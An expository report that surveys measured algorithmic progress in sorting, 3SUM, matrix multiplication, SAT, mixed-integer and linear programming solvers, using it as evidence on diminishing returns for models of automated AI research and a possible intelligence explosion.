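# Algorithmic Progress in Mature Computational Problems as Evidence about Approaching Limits

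## Algorithmic progress, its limits and how both are measured

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem on a computer. Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation, on the same hardware. Some problems, such as sorting a list, multiplying matrices or playing chess, have a record of such progress that spans forty years or more. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) found that researchers improved textbook algorithms less often after the 1970s.

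These records are relevant to how far AI systems could speed up their own development. AI companies are handing a growing share of their research to AI systems. Anthropic reports that AI systems carried out 26% of its research and development work on their own in August 2026, with people supervising only in broad outline, up from 1% in March. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better systems. Software improvements can be used in the research almost at once, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture. How far the gains compound depends partly on how soon improvements in efficiency run out. The paper lists these diminishing returns as one of four frictions, along with limits on computing power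 and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs.

This friction strongly affects whether the feedback loop sustains itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated the loop many times under different assumptions, holding hardware and human staff constant. The loop sustained itself in 49% of all runs, in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published figures for the rate of efficiency progress in AI differ by a factor of ten, and the AI record is short. This is why researchers also look at older fields, an interest that goes back at least to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted evidence on how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

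### Three measures that can disagree

The most direct measure is speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new running time on the same machine and inputs. If a program took 100 seconds and its successor takes 4, the speedup is 25. The figure holds only for the inputs chosen for the test.

Theorists prefer the order of growth, which describes how running time grows with the size of the input, n, and ignores constant factors. Suppose sorting a list of n file names takes 0.5(n² + n) steps. Theorists drop the smaller term and the constant factor, 0.5, and write O(n²). Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work, on any machine. An order of growth of O(n log n) is much better, because log n rises very slowly. In base 2, it is about 10 for a thousand items and about 20 for a million.

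Many problems have no exact answer, so researchers can't time how long a program takes to reach it. Instead, they fix the amount of computation and measure the quality of the result, such as a chess program's playing strength at a given number of seconds per move. How fast progress appears then depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess progress looks linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because ratings are logarithms of playing strength. Percentage scores have a worse problem, since they must flatten as they near 100, and some curves flatten for this reason alone. For example, a system that goes from 99% to 99.9% correct gains less than one point but makes a tenth as many errors.

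The measures can diverge widely. For example, suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps and a new one takes 100·n log n.

| Input size n | Old algorithm, n² steps | New algorithm, 100·n log n steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | about 66,000 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 2,000,000,000 | about 500 |

The new algorithm is an unqualified improvement when measured by order of growth, but it is between six and seven times slower on a benchmark of 100 items. If we instead fix the number of steps and measure quality by the largest input each algorithm can solve, which one is better depends on the budget. With 10,000 steps, the old algorithm handles 100 items and the new one only 22. With a trillion steps, the old algorithm handles a million items and the new one about 350 million.

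The two algorithms break even just below n = 1,000. Above this crossover size, the new algorithm outperforms the old one. Sometimes the constant factor is so large that inputs in practice never reach the crossover size, and computer scientists call such an algorithm galactic. The standard example is the matrix multiplication method that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of it or its successors. A field can therefore improve its algorithms' order of growth for decades without benefiting users. Programmers also speed up algorithms by cutting constant factors, which leaves the order of growth unchanged.

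### Proved limits, conjectured limits and barriers

Judging whether a field is approaching its limits requires knowing how good an algorithm could be. An upper bound is a running time that some known algorithm achieves. A lower bound is a running time that no algorithm can beat under a stated model of computation, which specifies the steps an algorithm may take. The headroom is the gap between the best known algorithm and the best possible one.

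For sorting by comparisons, the remaining room for improvement is known almost exactly. In this model, an algorithm can learn about the items only by checking which of two is larger. A list of 1,000 items can be in any of 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any algorithm therefore needs at least 8,530 comparisons on some lists. Merge sort, a textbook algorithm that sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, never needs more than 8,977. No algorithm can reduce that worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 5%.

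Counting sort makes no comparisons. It uses each item, which must be a whole number from a limited range, as an address in a table. Sherry and Thompson count about 4n steps for it, which doesn't contradict the lower bound for comparison sorting because that bound applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing items.

Few problems have a bound as tight as this one. Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that strong lower bounds for general models of computation are far beyond current techniques. One way to get them would be to prove that a problem needs large circuits of logic gates. But nobody has shown that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with the size of the input. Theorists therefore work with weaker models. Chukhin studies circuits in which a signal passes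 through at most a fixed number of gates, however large the input, and proves that exhaustive search is close to optimal in these circuits for the orthogonal vectors problem. The same question is open for ordinary algorithms.

Where theorists could not prove lower bounds outright, they turned to conditional ones, which hold only if an unproved hypothesis is true. *Superlinear Lower Bounds Based on ETH* (2020) gives the usual form, which states that no algorithm solves problem A faster than a certain time, assuming that no algorithm solves problem B faster than a certain other time. The proof uses a reduction, a procedure that converts any algorithm that beats the bound for A into one that beats the bound for B.

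3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, was a popular choice for B. The textbook algorithm takes O(n²) time, and decades of work had improved on this only by slowly growing factors. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) reduced the time to O(n^1.9992) in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuting the hypothesis that the exponent could not be lowered below 2. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the "ETH" of the 2020 title), which held that the time to solve a basic problem in logic must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

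The reductions are still valid, but *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) notes that a reduction from 3SUM is no longer evidence that a problem is hard. The same note derives many of the lost conditional lower bounds in geometry from a different hypothesis, which is also unproved. A proved lower bound of order n² for 3SUM also still holds, because it applies only to algorithms that examine the numbers solely through weighted sums of at most three at a time. The new algorithm is not restricted in this way.

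The algorithm by Alman and Vassilevska Williams overturned a belief about the order of growth of 3SUM's running time, but for users the problem is as hard as before. At a billion numbers, n² exceeds n^1.9992 by less than 2%, and they call the algorithm's hidden constants enormous.

A method barrier is a proof that one family of techniques cannot go below some value, though other techniques might. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, examined the line of work that had produced the fastest known ways to multiply two n×n matrices by analysing ever higher powers of one algebraic identity. They proved that this exact approach could never reach a running time of O(n^2.3725), and that a wide class of variants could never reach O(n^2.3078). The best exponent today is below 2.372, so later work has passed the first of these barriers. The only obvious limit on every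 method is n², the time it takes to write down the answer, so the proof leaves open whether methods outside that class could reach exponents between 2 and 2.3078.

### Three explanations for a flattening curve

When gains in a field shrink year after year, the field may be nearing the limit of the problem itself or of the current method, or less effort may be going in. Sherry and Thompson raise similar possibilities for the slowdown in their data and leave the cause open. The explanations imply quite different futures and different evidence to look for in the records.

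Slowing progress is saturation if little room for improvement is left. In that case, the best algorithm should be close to a proved lower bound, as merge sort is. Unrelated methods should reach about the same performance, and additional researchers should achieve less and less. No late breakthrough should arrive unless someone changes the rules of the problem.

An exhausted method produces the same flat curve even when there is plenty of room for improvement. Refining the familiar technique brings smaller and smaller gains, but a new technique can restart progress abruptly. Before that happens, a method barrier is the best possible evidence that the method, rather than the problem, is limiting progress. Ord makes a similar distinction for AI, where even an optimal neural network may fall far short of the best system that the same amount of computation could support.

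When progress slows because effort is falling, the number of authors, papers or experiments drops along with the gains, while the gain per unit of effort stays roughly steady. Progress should pick up when people or machines return to the problem, using ideas the field already has.

In practice, the causes interact. Researchers leave a field when they believe it has reached its limit, so a mistaken belief in saturation can cause a real decline in effort. Sherry and Thompson see a similar ambiguity in the rise of approximate algorithms, which may have drawn researchers away from exact ones or attracted them because exact ones had stopped improving. A lack of progress can also be mistaken for saturation. 3SUM had not reached its limit, even though its running time had barely improved for decades and many other problems seemed to confirm its hardness.

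### The returns parameter

Economists who study research have a compact way to express how quickly improvements get harder to find. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If A is efficiency, C is all the research effort to date, and A₀ and C₀ are their starting values, then

A = A₀ · (C / C₀)^r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an example to show why r = 1 separates accelerating progress from slowing progress when AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the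 second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and progress accelerates. At r = 1, each doubling requires exactly twice the research of the last. If the required research triples each time, r is about 0.6, and if it grows by half, r is about 1.7.

Published estimates of the returns to software R&D fall on both sides of 1. They include those in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which draw partly on chess engines and mathematical solvers. Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the data behind such work flawed (*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*).

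Another problem matters more for the study of limits. With a constant r, the formula has no ceiling, so enough effort can achieve any level of efficiency, however low r is. Ord calls this a by-product of the simple power law, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI progress meets computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are. Recent data might not reveal them either. In the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A field at 1% of its ceiling therefore grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, a difference too small to detect with any existing dataset on AI.

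Even when r starts well above 1, too little headroom can prevent a large acceleration. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation and with r constant at the average of some central estimates, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. This would take about eight and a half doublings of software quality, or a roughly 360-fold improvement on the same hardware. If the headroom remaining at full automation is less than 360-fold, software alone cannot produce the tenfold acceleration.

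## SAT and mixed-integer programming solvers

The satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. Mixed-integer programming asks for the best value of a linear objective, such as profit or distance, under linear constraints, when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, and companies use mixed-integer programs to plan routes, crews and production. Both problems are NP-hard. Solvers have become far better at practical instances without any improvement in the worst-case order of growth of running time. The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 came too late to contribute to these gains.

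Nobody has proved a useful lower bound for either problem on ordinary computers, so it is unknown how much further solvers could improve. The records of past progress, however, are unusually good. SAT researchers have used the same file format since 1993, so programs written decades apart can run on the same inputs and the same machine.

### How a modern SAT solver works

A solver reads the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. In *CaDiCaL 3.0*, Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026) illustrate their solver with a dress code of four clauses:

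1. no tie, or a shirt
2. a tie or a shirt
3. no tie, or no shirt
4. a tie, a shirt or a hat

Suppose the solver first guesses that the person wears a hat. This satisfies clause 4 and forces nothing else. Next it guesses a tie. Now only a shirt can satisfy clause 1, so the solver must add one, a step called propagation. But wearing both a tie and a shirt violates clause 3, so the solver has reached a conflict.

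The solver then traces the conflict to its causes. Clauses 1 and 3 together rule out a tie, so the solver adds "no tie" as a fifth clause. Because the hat had nothing to do with the conflict, the solver jumps back past both guesses to the beginning, where the new clause applies at once. Without a tie, clause 2 forces a shirt, and all the clauses hold.

Researchers call this method conflict-driven clause learning. Its predecessor, DPLL (1962), also guesses and propagates, but after a conflict it only reverses the latest guess and keeps no record of the cause. In a formula with 20 other variables, it could reach the same conflict over the tie under each of about a million combinations of their values.

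In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special implementation tricks. On a 2019 machine, with 15 minutes per instance, Knuth's DPLL solver, which does not learn clauses, solved 4 of 200 instances, and his clause-learning solver solved 98. Simplifying the formulas first raised the DPLL figure to 45 but the clause-learning figure only to 104.

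Clause learning also has a proved limit. Combining two clauses into a third, as the solver did with clauses 1 and 3, is a step of resolution, and when plain clause learning shows that a formula has no solution, its steps amount to a resolution proof. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of a simple fact, that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon each, must grow exponentially with n. This is a method barrier, because tuning cannot make plain clause learning fast on such formulas, but other kinds of reasoning handle them easily. Some of the recent gains came from adding such reasoning.

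### Thirty years of solvers on one machine

The most thorough comparison of old and new solvers is *The SAT Museum* by Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023). They collected nearly all the winners of the SAT Competition, which has run in most years since 2002, along with some older solvers. Many download links were dead, and some developers had to search their old computers for the code. The team repaired code that no longer compiled or gave wrong answers, then ran every solver on identical machines from 2016 with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. An extended version, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024), added more solvers and a set of 5,355 instances from two decades of competitions.

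| Year | Solver | Main additions | Solved, of 400 (2022 set) | Solved, of 5,355 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | GRASP | Clause learning | 7 | 795 |
| 2001 | Chaff | Cheaper propagation, better guesses | 47 | 1,715 |
| 2005 | SatELite + MiniSat | Simplification before the search | 148 | 2,598 |
| 2008 | MiniSat | Simplification built into the solver | 190 | 3,027 |
| 2011 | Glucose | Better choice of which learned clauses to keep | 191 | 3,214 |
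| 2014 | Lingeling | Advanced simplification during the search | 205 | 3,470 |
| 2016 | MapleSAT | Separate modes for formulas with and without solutions | 237 | 3,570 |
| 2020 | Kissat | Local search to guide guesses | 276 | 3,886 |
| 2021 | Kissat-MAB | More stable choice of guesses | 284 | 3,953 |
| 2024 | Kissat (preview) | Detection of duplicate circuit parts, new variables | 301 | – |

Chaff's main idea for propagation was to watch only two alternatives per clause, since a clause cannot force a variable's value while two of its alternatives remain open. Chaff also preferred to guess variables that had appeared in recent conflicts. MiniSat, first released in 2003, shortened learned clauses and implemented the whole method in clean code that many later teams built on. Learned clauses accumulate by the million and slow the solver down, so Glucose scored each one by how many separate guesses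 it connects and deleted those with poor scores. PrecoSAT, the 2009 winner, was the first to interrupt the search regularly to simplify the formula, and Lingeling took this further. Kissat has fewer of these simplifications than its predecessor CaDiCaL but schedules them more aggressively.

Biere and colleagues describe progress as rather slow in a typical year, with a jump every three to five years. They date one jump to around 2006, when preprocessing arrived, and another to 2016 or 2019, depending on the instances.

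Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created GRASP, had both argued that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. The museum's curators set out to refute this, and their counts support them on performance, since the 2021 winner solves almost twice as many of the 2022 instances as the 2005 winner. But every solver in the table still uses clause learning. The field has made large gains by adding to this central method, which it has not replaced in more than 25 years.

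Whether progress has slowed depends on the scale. On the 2022 set, winners gained about 14 instances a year from 2001 to 2011 and about 9 a year from 2011 to 2021. This looks like a slowdown, but fewer instances were left to gain. The share of remaining unsolved instances that fell each year gives a different picture:

| Instance set | Yearly fall in unsolved instances, to 2011 | Yearly fall, 2011 to 2021 |
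|---|---|---|
| 2022 competition (400) | 5.1% (from 2001) | 5.7% |
| Two decades of competitions (5,355) | 5.2% (from 2001) | 4.1% |
| 2004 competition (324) | 13% (from 2004) | 2.6% |

Progress has not slowed on the newest set of instances, but it nearly stopped on the 2004 set. Almost every winner since 2016 solves exactly 81 of the satisfiable instances from 2004, so there may be hardly any left to find. The 60 instances that the best solvers of 2020 and 2021 could not solve may need a different method. The newest set may also favor recent solvers, because developers tune their programs on recent competitions and submit instances themselves.

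The curators acknowledge that they compete in or organise the contest and have an interest in showing progress. They tried to limit the tuning problem by using sets from 2002 onwards, and newer solvers did better on all of them. The evidence from outside the competition is more mixed. They cite a study of solvers embedded in larger optimisation programs, where the solver has to solve a long series of related problems. In that study, the winners from 2016 to 2020 improved on MiniSat in only two families of problems. On another task of this kind, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin.

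### New solvers on a Pentium III

The museum holds hardware fixed, but Fichte and colleagues varied both hardware and software to compare their progress. One team consisted of three old solvers (GRASP, zChaff and siege, from 1996 to 2003) on a 2019 server. The other consisted of three newer solvers (Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSAT, from 2016 and 2019) on a 1999 Pentium III. All the solvers ran on the same 200 instances, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per instance.

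| Average solved, of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. The two teams tied at 124 when the count included every instance that at least one team member had solved.

The same change of software raised the number of solved instances by 41 on the 1999 machine and by 111 on the 2019 machine. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore depends on modern hardware. MapleSAT, the winner of the 2019 competition, solved the most instances on the new machine but, of the three new solvers, the fewest on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and tuning for modern hardware partly explain its poor result on the old machine.

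Biere and colleagues call this experiment "bogus". The instance set was small and unusual, and nobody checked the answers. On one formula that has no solution, zChaff reported a solution within a tenth of a second, and GRASP made the same mistake. Such errors inflate the old solvers' scores, and Biere and colleagues say correcting them makes the new software look much better than in the published result. The approximate tie between hardware and software therefore probably overstates hardware's contribution.

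### The competitions of 2024 to 2026

Winning scores from different years are hard to compare. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kissat won by solving 306 of 400 instances, ahead of a runner-up with 290. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, a Kissat variant called AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400. But between the two competitions, the organisers moved to new machines with less memory and changed most of the instances.

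Kissat's developers entered essentially the same version in both years. In 2025 it came second with 321, so most of the rise from 306 to 327 did not come from better software. The gain from better software was six instances, and Pollitt and colleagues found the same difference when they reran the new winner and Kissat without proof checking (340 against 334). The new winner solved ten more satisfiable instances than Kissat but four fewer unsatisfiable ones.

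In July 2026 the winning score was 276. The research group SAtRes reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool for breaking symmetries. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver that has ruled out one case can skip the mirror-image case. The lower score does not show that solvers got worse, because the machines and instances had changed again, and the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed the organisers to use between 300 and 600 instances. The rules also put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate sub-tracks, so the regular winners may no longer be the best solvers available.

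SAtRes also gives results for its own parallel solver, Mallob, which solved 300 instances with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per instance, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The second setup allowed five times as much processor time per instance. Large clusters waste some of their computing power, but a gain of only one instance still suggests that most of the unsolved instances would take much more computation than these limits allow.

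### Branch and bound, cutting planes and presolve

Mixed-integer solvers also search a tree of cases, but they use arithmetic to discard most of the tree. Suppose a workshop earns 5 per lamp and 4 per shelf. A lamp takes 6 hours and 1 plank, and a shelf takes 4 hours and 2 planks. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 planks.

The solver first ignores the requirement that the numbers be whole. What remains is a linear program, which it can solve quickly, and the answer is 3 lamps and 1.5 shelves, for earnings of 21. No plan with whole numbers can earn more than this. To get rid of the half shelf, the solver splits the problem into two branches:

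- With at least 2 shelves, the best plan is 2 lamps and 2 shelves, which earns 18.
- With at most 1 shelf, the linear program allows 3⅓ lamps and 1 shelf, for about 20.7. This could still beat 18, so the solver splits again. With at least 4 lamps, it finds a plan with 4 lamps and no shelves, which earns 20. With at most 3 lamps, no plan earns more than 19, so it discards that branch.

This is branch and bound, and the answer is 4 lamps. Rounding down the first solution would have given 3 lamps and 1 shelf, which earns 19.

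A cutting plane is an extra constraint that excludes fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number plan. Halving the hours constraint and adding the plank constraint shows that the total number of lamps and shelves is at most 4.5. The total must be a whole number, so it is at most 4. With this constraint added, the linear program gives 4 lamps, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

Presolve shrinks the problem before the search starts. For example, it can deduce that 24 hours are enough for at most 4 lamps, and 6 planks for at most 3 shelves. In large models, such deductions can fix many variables and remove many constraints. Each branch requires solving another linear program, so faster linear programming also helps, but it is seldom the bottleneck. Gurobi (2017), which sells one of the leading solvers, estimated that linear programming was the bottleneck in only about 2% of mixed-integer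 models.

According to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), by the end of the 1990s researchers routinely found provably optimal solutions to practical problems with thousands of variables and hundreds of constraints. In 1999, however, Cornuéjols and Dawande described market split problems, a family that proved especially hard for solvers that combine branching with cuts.

### From a factor of 1.9 a year to 1.2

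The best-known measurements come from Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. In a history published in 2012, he reported running successive versions of CPLEX on 1,892 models. Between version 1.2 in 1991 and version 11 in 2007, the software alone became more than 29,000 times faster, a factor of about 1.9 a year. A later chart by Bixby, reproduced in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), extends the series to 2019 with Gurobi, again excluding hardware gains.

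CPLEX 6.5, released in the late 1990s, was nearly ten times faster than the previous version, largely because its developers worked through decades of published theory that solvers had not yet used. For instance, Ralph Gomory had proposed general cutting planes in the late 1950s, but most practitioners long thought them useless. A field can use up such a backlog only once, and without this release Bixby's yearly factor would be about 1.65.

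Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared solvers from the start and end of the period covered in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). On average, algorithms for mixed-integer programs became about 50 times faster and hardware about 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of around 1,000 times. Over 19 years, speed grew by a factor of about 1.23 a year from algorithms and 1.17 from hardware.

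The two periods overlap, and their figures for yearly software progress are hard to reconcile, though at face value they show a fall from 90% to 23%. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the gains in the CPLEX and Gurobi series as steady over 21 years. A gain of 90% a year from 2001 to 2012 would give a speedup of more than 1,000 times, over twenty times what Koch and colleagues found for the whole period to 2020.

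The choice of problems probably explains much of the gap. A comparison of consecutive versions can include problems that were hard at the time, as long as both versions could solve them. Multiplying the speedups from many such comparisons therefore counts progress on harder and harder problems. A direct comparison between 2001 and 2020 works only for problems that the 2001 solver could finish, and many of these were never very hard. Koch and colleagues say that speedups vary a great deal between problems and that their averages considerably underestimate progress, because new solvers need only seconds for many problems that the old ones could not solve.

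Bixby's figures also have weaknesses. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that the person who designed the benchmark and analyzed the results ran the company Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. But the time limit made early solvers look better than they were, because they hit it more often. The paper also attributes some of the smoothness to averaging over many problems of different difficulty.

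These two studies therefore do not establish that progress in mixed-integer programming slowed by a factor of four. Progress has probably slowed somewhat since the 1990s, given how much of the early gain came from the backlog, but it is not known by how much.

### What could make a slowdown look larger or smaller

Time limits can hide most of a speedup. Suppose an old solver would need ten years for a problem and a new one takes ten seconds, a speedup of about 30 million times. A direct comparison under a time limit must either leave the problem out or treat the old solver as if it had finished at the limit. The SAT Competition ranks solvers by average running time, counting each unsolved instance as twice the limit. On the museum's 2022 instances, this rule gives averages of about 9,000 seconds for Chaff (2001), 5,700 for Glucose (2011) and 3,600 for Kissat-MAB (2021). These figures imply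 progress of only about 5% a year in both decades. However, Chaff failed on 353 of the 400 instances, and each failure counts as 10,000 seconds no matter how much longer Chaff would have needed.

Some of the largest gains don't appear as speedups, because older solvers had no realistic chance of solving the problem. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2024) describe how the 2024 version of Kissat recognises logic gates inside a formula and merges those with the same type and inputs. Kissat can then instantly prove that two identical circuits are equivalent, while plain clause learning fails. The competition would record this gain as just one more solved instance.

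The choice of instances can even change whether a newer solver appears better than an older one. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, first shortens a formula by adding new variables, which takes it beyond ordinary resolution. In the museum's tests, it beat the 2021 winner by 285 to 223 on the 2023 instances but lost by 272 to 284 on the 2022 instances. The 2023 SAT Competition used 306 new instances out of 400, many of them from competitors. Biere and colleagues note that teams had arguably submitted problems that suited these new techniques, and wonder whether this caused a large bias.

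Averages over mixed sets of instances can also hide larger gains on particular kinds of problem. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) tested a new way of deciding which learned clauses to keep. On the 2022 competition instances, the method raised Kissat's score from 297 to 301 and cut its penalised average time by 4.7%. On complex arithmetic circuits, it cut that time by roughly 40% and improved results on more than 93% of the instances.

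Public data on the performance of mixed-integer programming solvers has become less complete. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has run independent comparisons for more than two decades. As he explains in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, he has archived his talks since 2002 so that others can follow the development. He puts the historic speedup at a factor of a trillion, which makes sense only if it includes decades of faster hardware. But IBM and FICO withdrew their solvers, CPLEX and XPRESS, from his public tables after 2018, and Gurobi withdrew in 2024. If the best results in the tables stop improving, the reason could now be that the fastest solvers are missing, and vendors' own figures for their new releases are hard to check.

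Newer companies have partly filled the gap. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several Chinese solvers released since 2019, including COPT from Cardinal Operations and MindOpt from Alibaba, and notes that some have ranked among the top performers in Mittelmann's tests. The newcomers caught up within a few years, which might mean that the leaders had little room left to pull ahead. However, the newcomers probably rely on the same combination of branching, cuts and presolve, so their success is much weaker evidence about the limits of the problem than about the limits of that method.

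## Linear programming solvers, from the simplex method to graphics processors

A linear program is a mixed-integer program without the requirement that any variable be a whole number. For the workshop from the last section, with x lamps and y shelves, the task is to maximise 5x + 4y subject to

- 6x + 4y ≤ 24 (hours)
- x + 2y ≤ 6 (planks)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The plans that satisfy all these constraints form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). Because the objective is linear, at least one corner is among the best plans. Here the best corner is (3, 1.5), which earns 21.

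### Why the standard methods need factorisation

The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region. In the workshop example, it starts at (0, 0), moves to (4, 0), which earns 20, and then to (3, 1.5). It stops there because the next corner earns only 12. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region instead. They add a penalty that grows steeply near the edges, find the best plan with the penalty included, and then shrink the penalty step by step, which moves the plan towards the best corner.

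*An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) recounts that the simplex method usually works well in practice, though in the worst case the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that another method always finishes in polynomial time, but it was too slow to be useful. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 had a better guarantee and was practical. No proved lower bound rules out much faster methods.

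Both standard methods must solve a system of linear equations at each step. Solvers do this by factorising a matrix, that is, writing it as a product of triangular matrices. The first equation of a triangular system has one unknown and each later equation adds one more, so the solver finds the unknowns one after another. This makes the work hard to spread over the thousands of small cores in a graphics processor (GPU). The steps of the simplex method must also run in sequence, because each starts from the corner where the last one ended.

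Factorisation also takes a lot of memory, because the factors of a matrix that is mostly zeros can contain many more nonzero entries than the matrix itself. Lu and Yang measured this on 383 linear programs averaging 4.9 megabytes. The factorisation that interior-point methods typically use took an extra 481 megabytes on average, while multiplying the matrix by a vector took less than one. This is a serious constraint on GPUs, which usually have much less memory than large servers.

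### The 43,000-fold claim

*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gives a much-quoted example of algorithmic progress, which it credits to Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

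The second factor matches an experiment that Robert Bixby reports in his slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). He ran three versions of his solver, CPLEX, on a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and gives all the times for a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500 over the 1988 version.

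The 82-year figure, by contrast, was probably calculated rather than measured. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, the assumed gain from hardware, gives about 82 years.

The experiment held the machine fixed but tested only one very large model. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, object that one case study is little evidence about algorithms in general. It is also weak evidence about linear programming. The production-planning model became about 91 times faster to solve between the 1997 and 2003 versions, but Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bixby that found an average speedup of only 2.3 times from 1997 to 2001 across 677 models. For models with more than 500,000 constraints, the speedup exceeded 20 times.

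*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives a better figure, based on a whole set of test models. From 1988 to 2004, algorithms became about 3,300 times faster and machines about 1,600 times faster. The gain from algorithms was still larger, but by a factor of two instead of 43. *Future perspectives of optimization* (Grötschel, 2014) also uses this broader figure and credits it to Bixby.

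Even 3,300 is somewhat high, because it compares the original form of simplex with the fastest of three methods for each model. Bixby concedes that choosing the fastest is debatable. A user doesn't know in advance which method will be fastest, and running all three at once takes extra computation.

| Test | Period | Speedup from algorithms | Per year | Speedup from hardware | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
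| One production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 104% | about 1,000 | 58% |
| Bixby's set of models | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% | 1,600 | 59% |
| Koch and colleagues' set | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% | 20 | 17% |

### A field that looked finished twice

By the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex method, people in the field generally thought it had little room left to improve. Bixby (2022) recalls in *Linear Programming*, a set of slides on the field's history, that he sought funding for research on linear programming software in 1987 and 1988 and got none.

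One airline model shows how much the simplex method could still be improved after an interior-point method had outperformed it. The model had only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, but the first version of CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without even finding a feasible plan. An interior-point program then solved it in 20 minutes, and a colleague advised Bixby to give up on simplex. Instead, he tried the dual simplex method, which searches over prices for the constraints rather than over plans, and combined it with a better rule for choosing the next step. When a later version of CPLEX ran all the methods on one workstation, the original simplex method took 27,765 seconds on this model, the interior-point method took 1,400, and the improved dual simplex method took 273, making it about 100 times faster than the original.

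The next plateau lasted longer. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had barely improved since 2004. In his 2022 slides, he extended this period to about 2015 and reported a roughly threefold speedup of simplex on large models over the next seven years. The ninefold gain in the table does not directly contradict this, because it includes the years before 2004 and counts some benefits of using up to eight processor cores as algorithmic.

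Progress was faster on the largest problems. Koch and colleagues describe a model with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when it became public in 2008. The first successful run, in 2009, took 139 days, and a later run on a machine with 88 cores took 16.5 hours. Much of the progress on such problems came from larger memories and from interior-point methods that use many cores.

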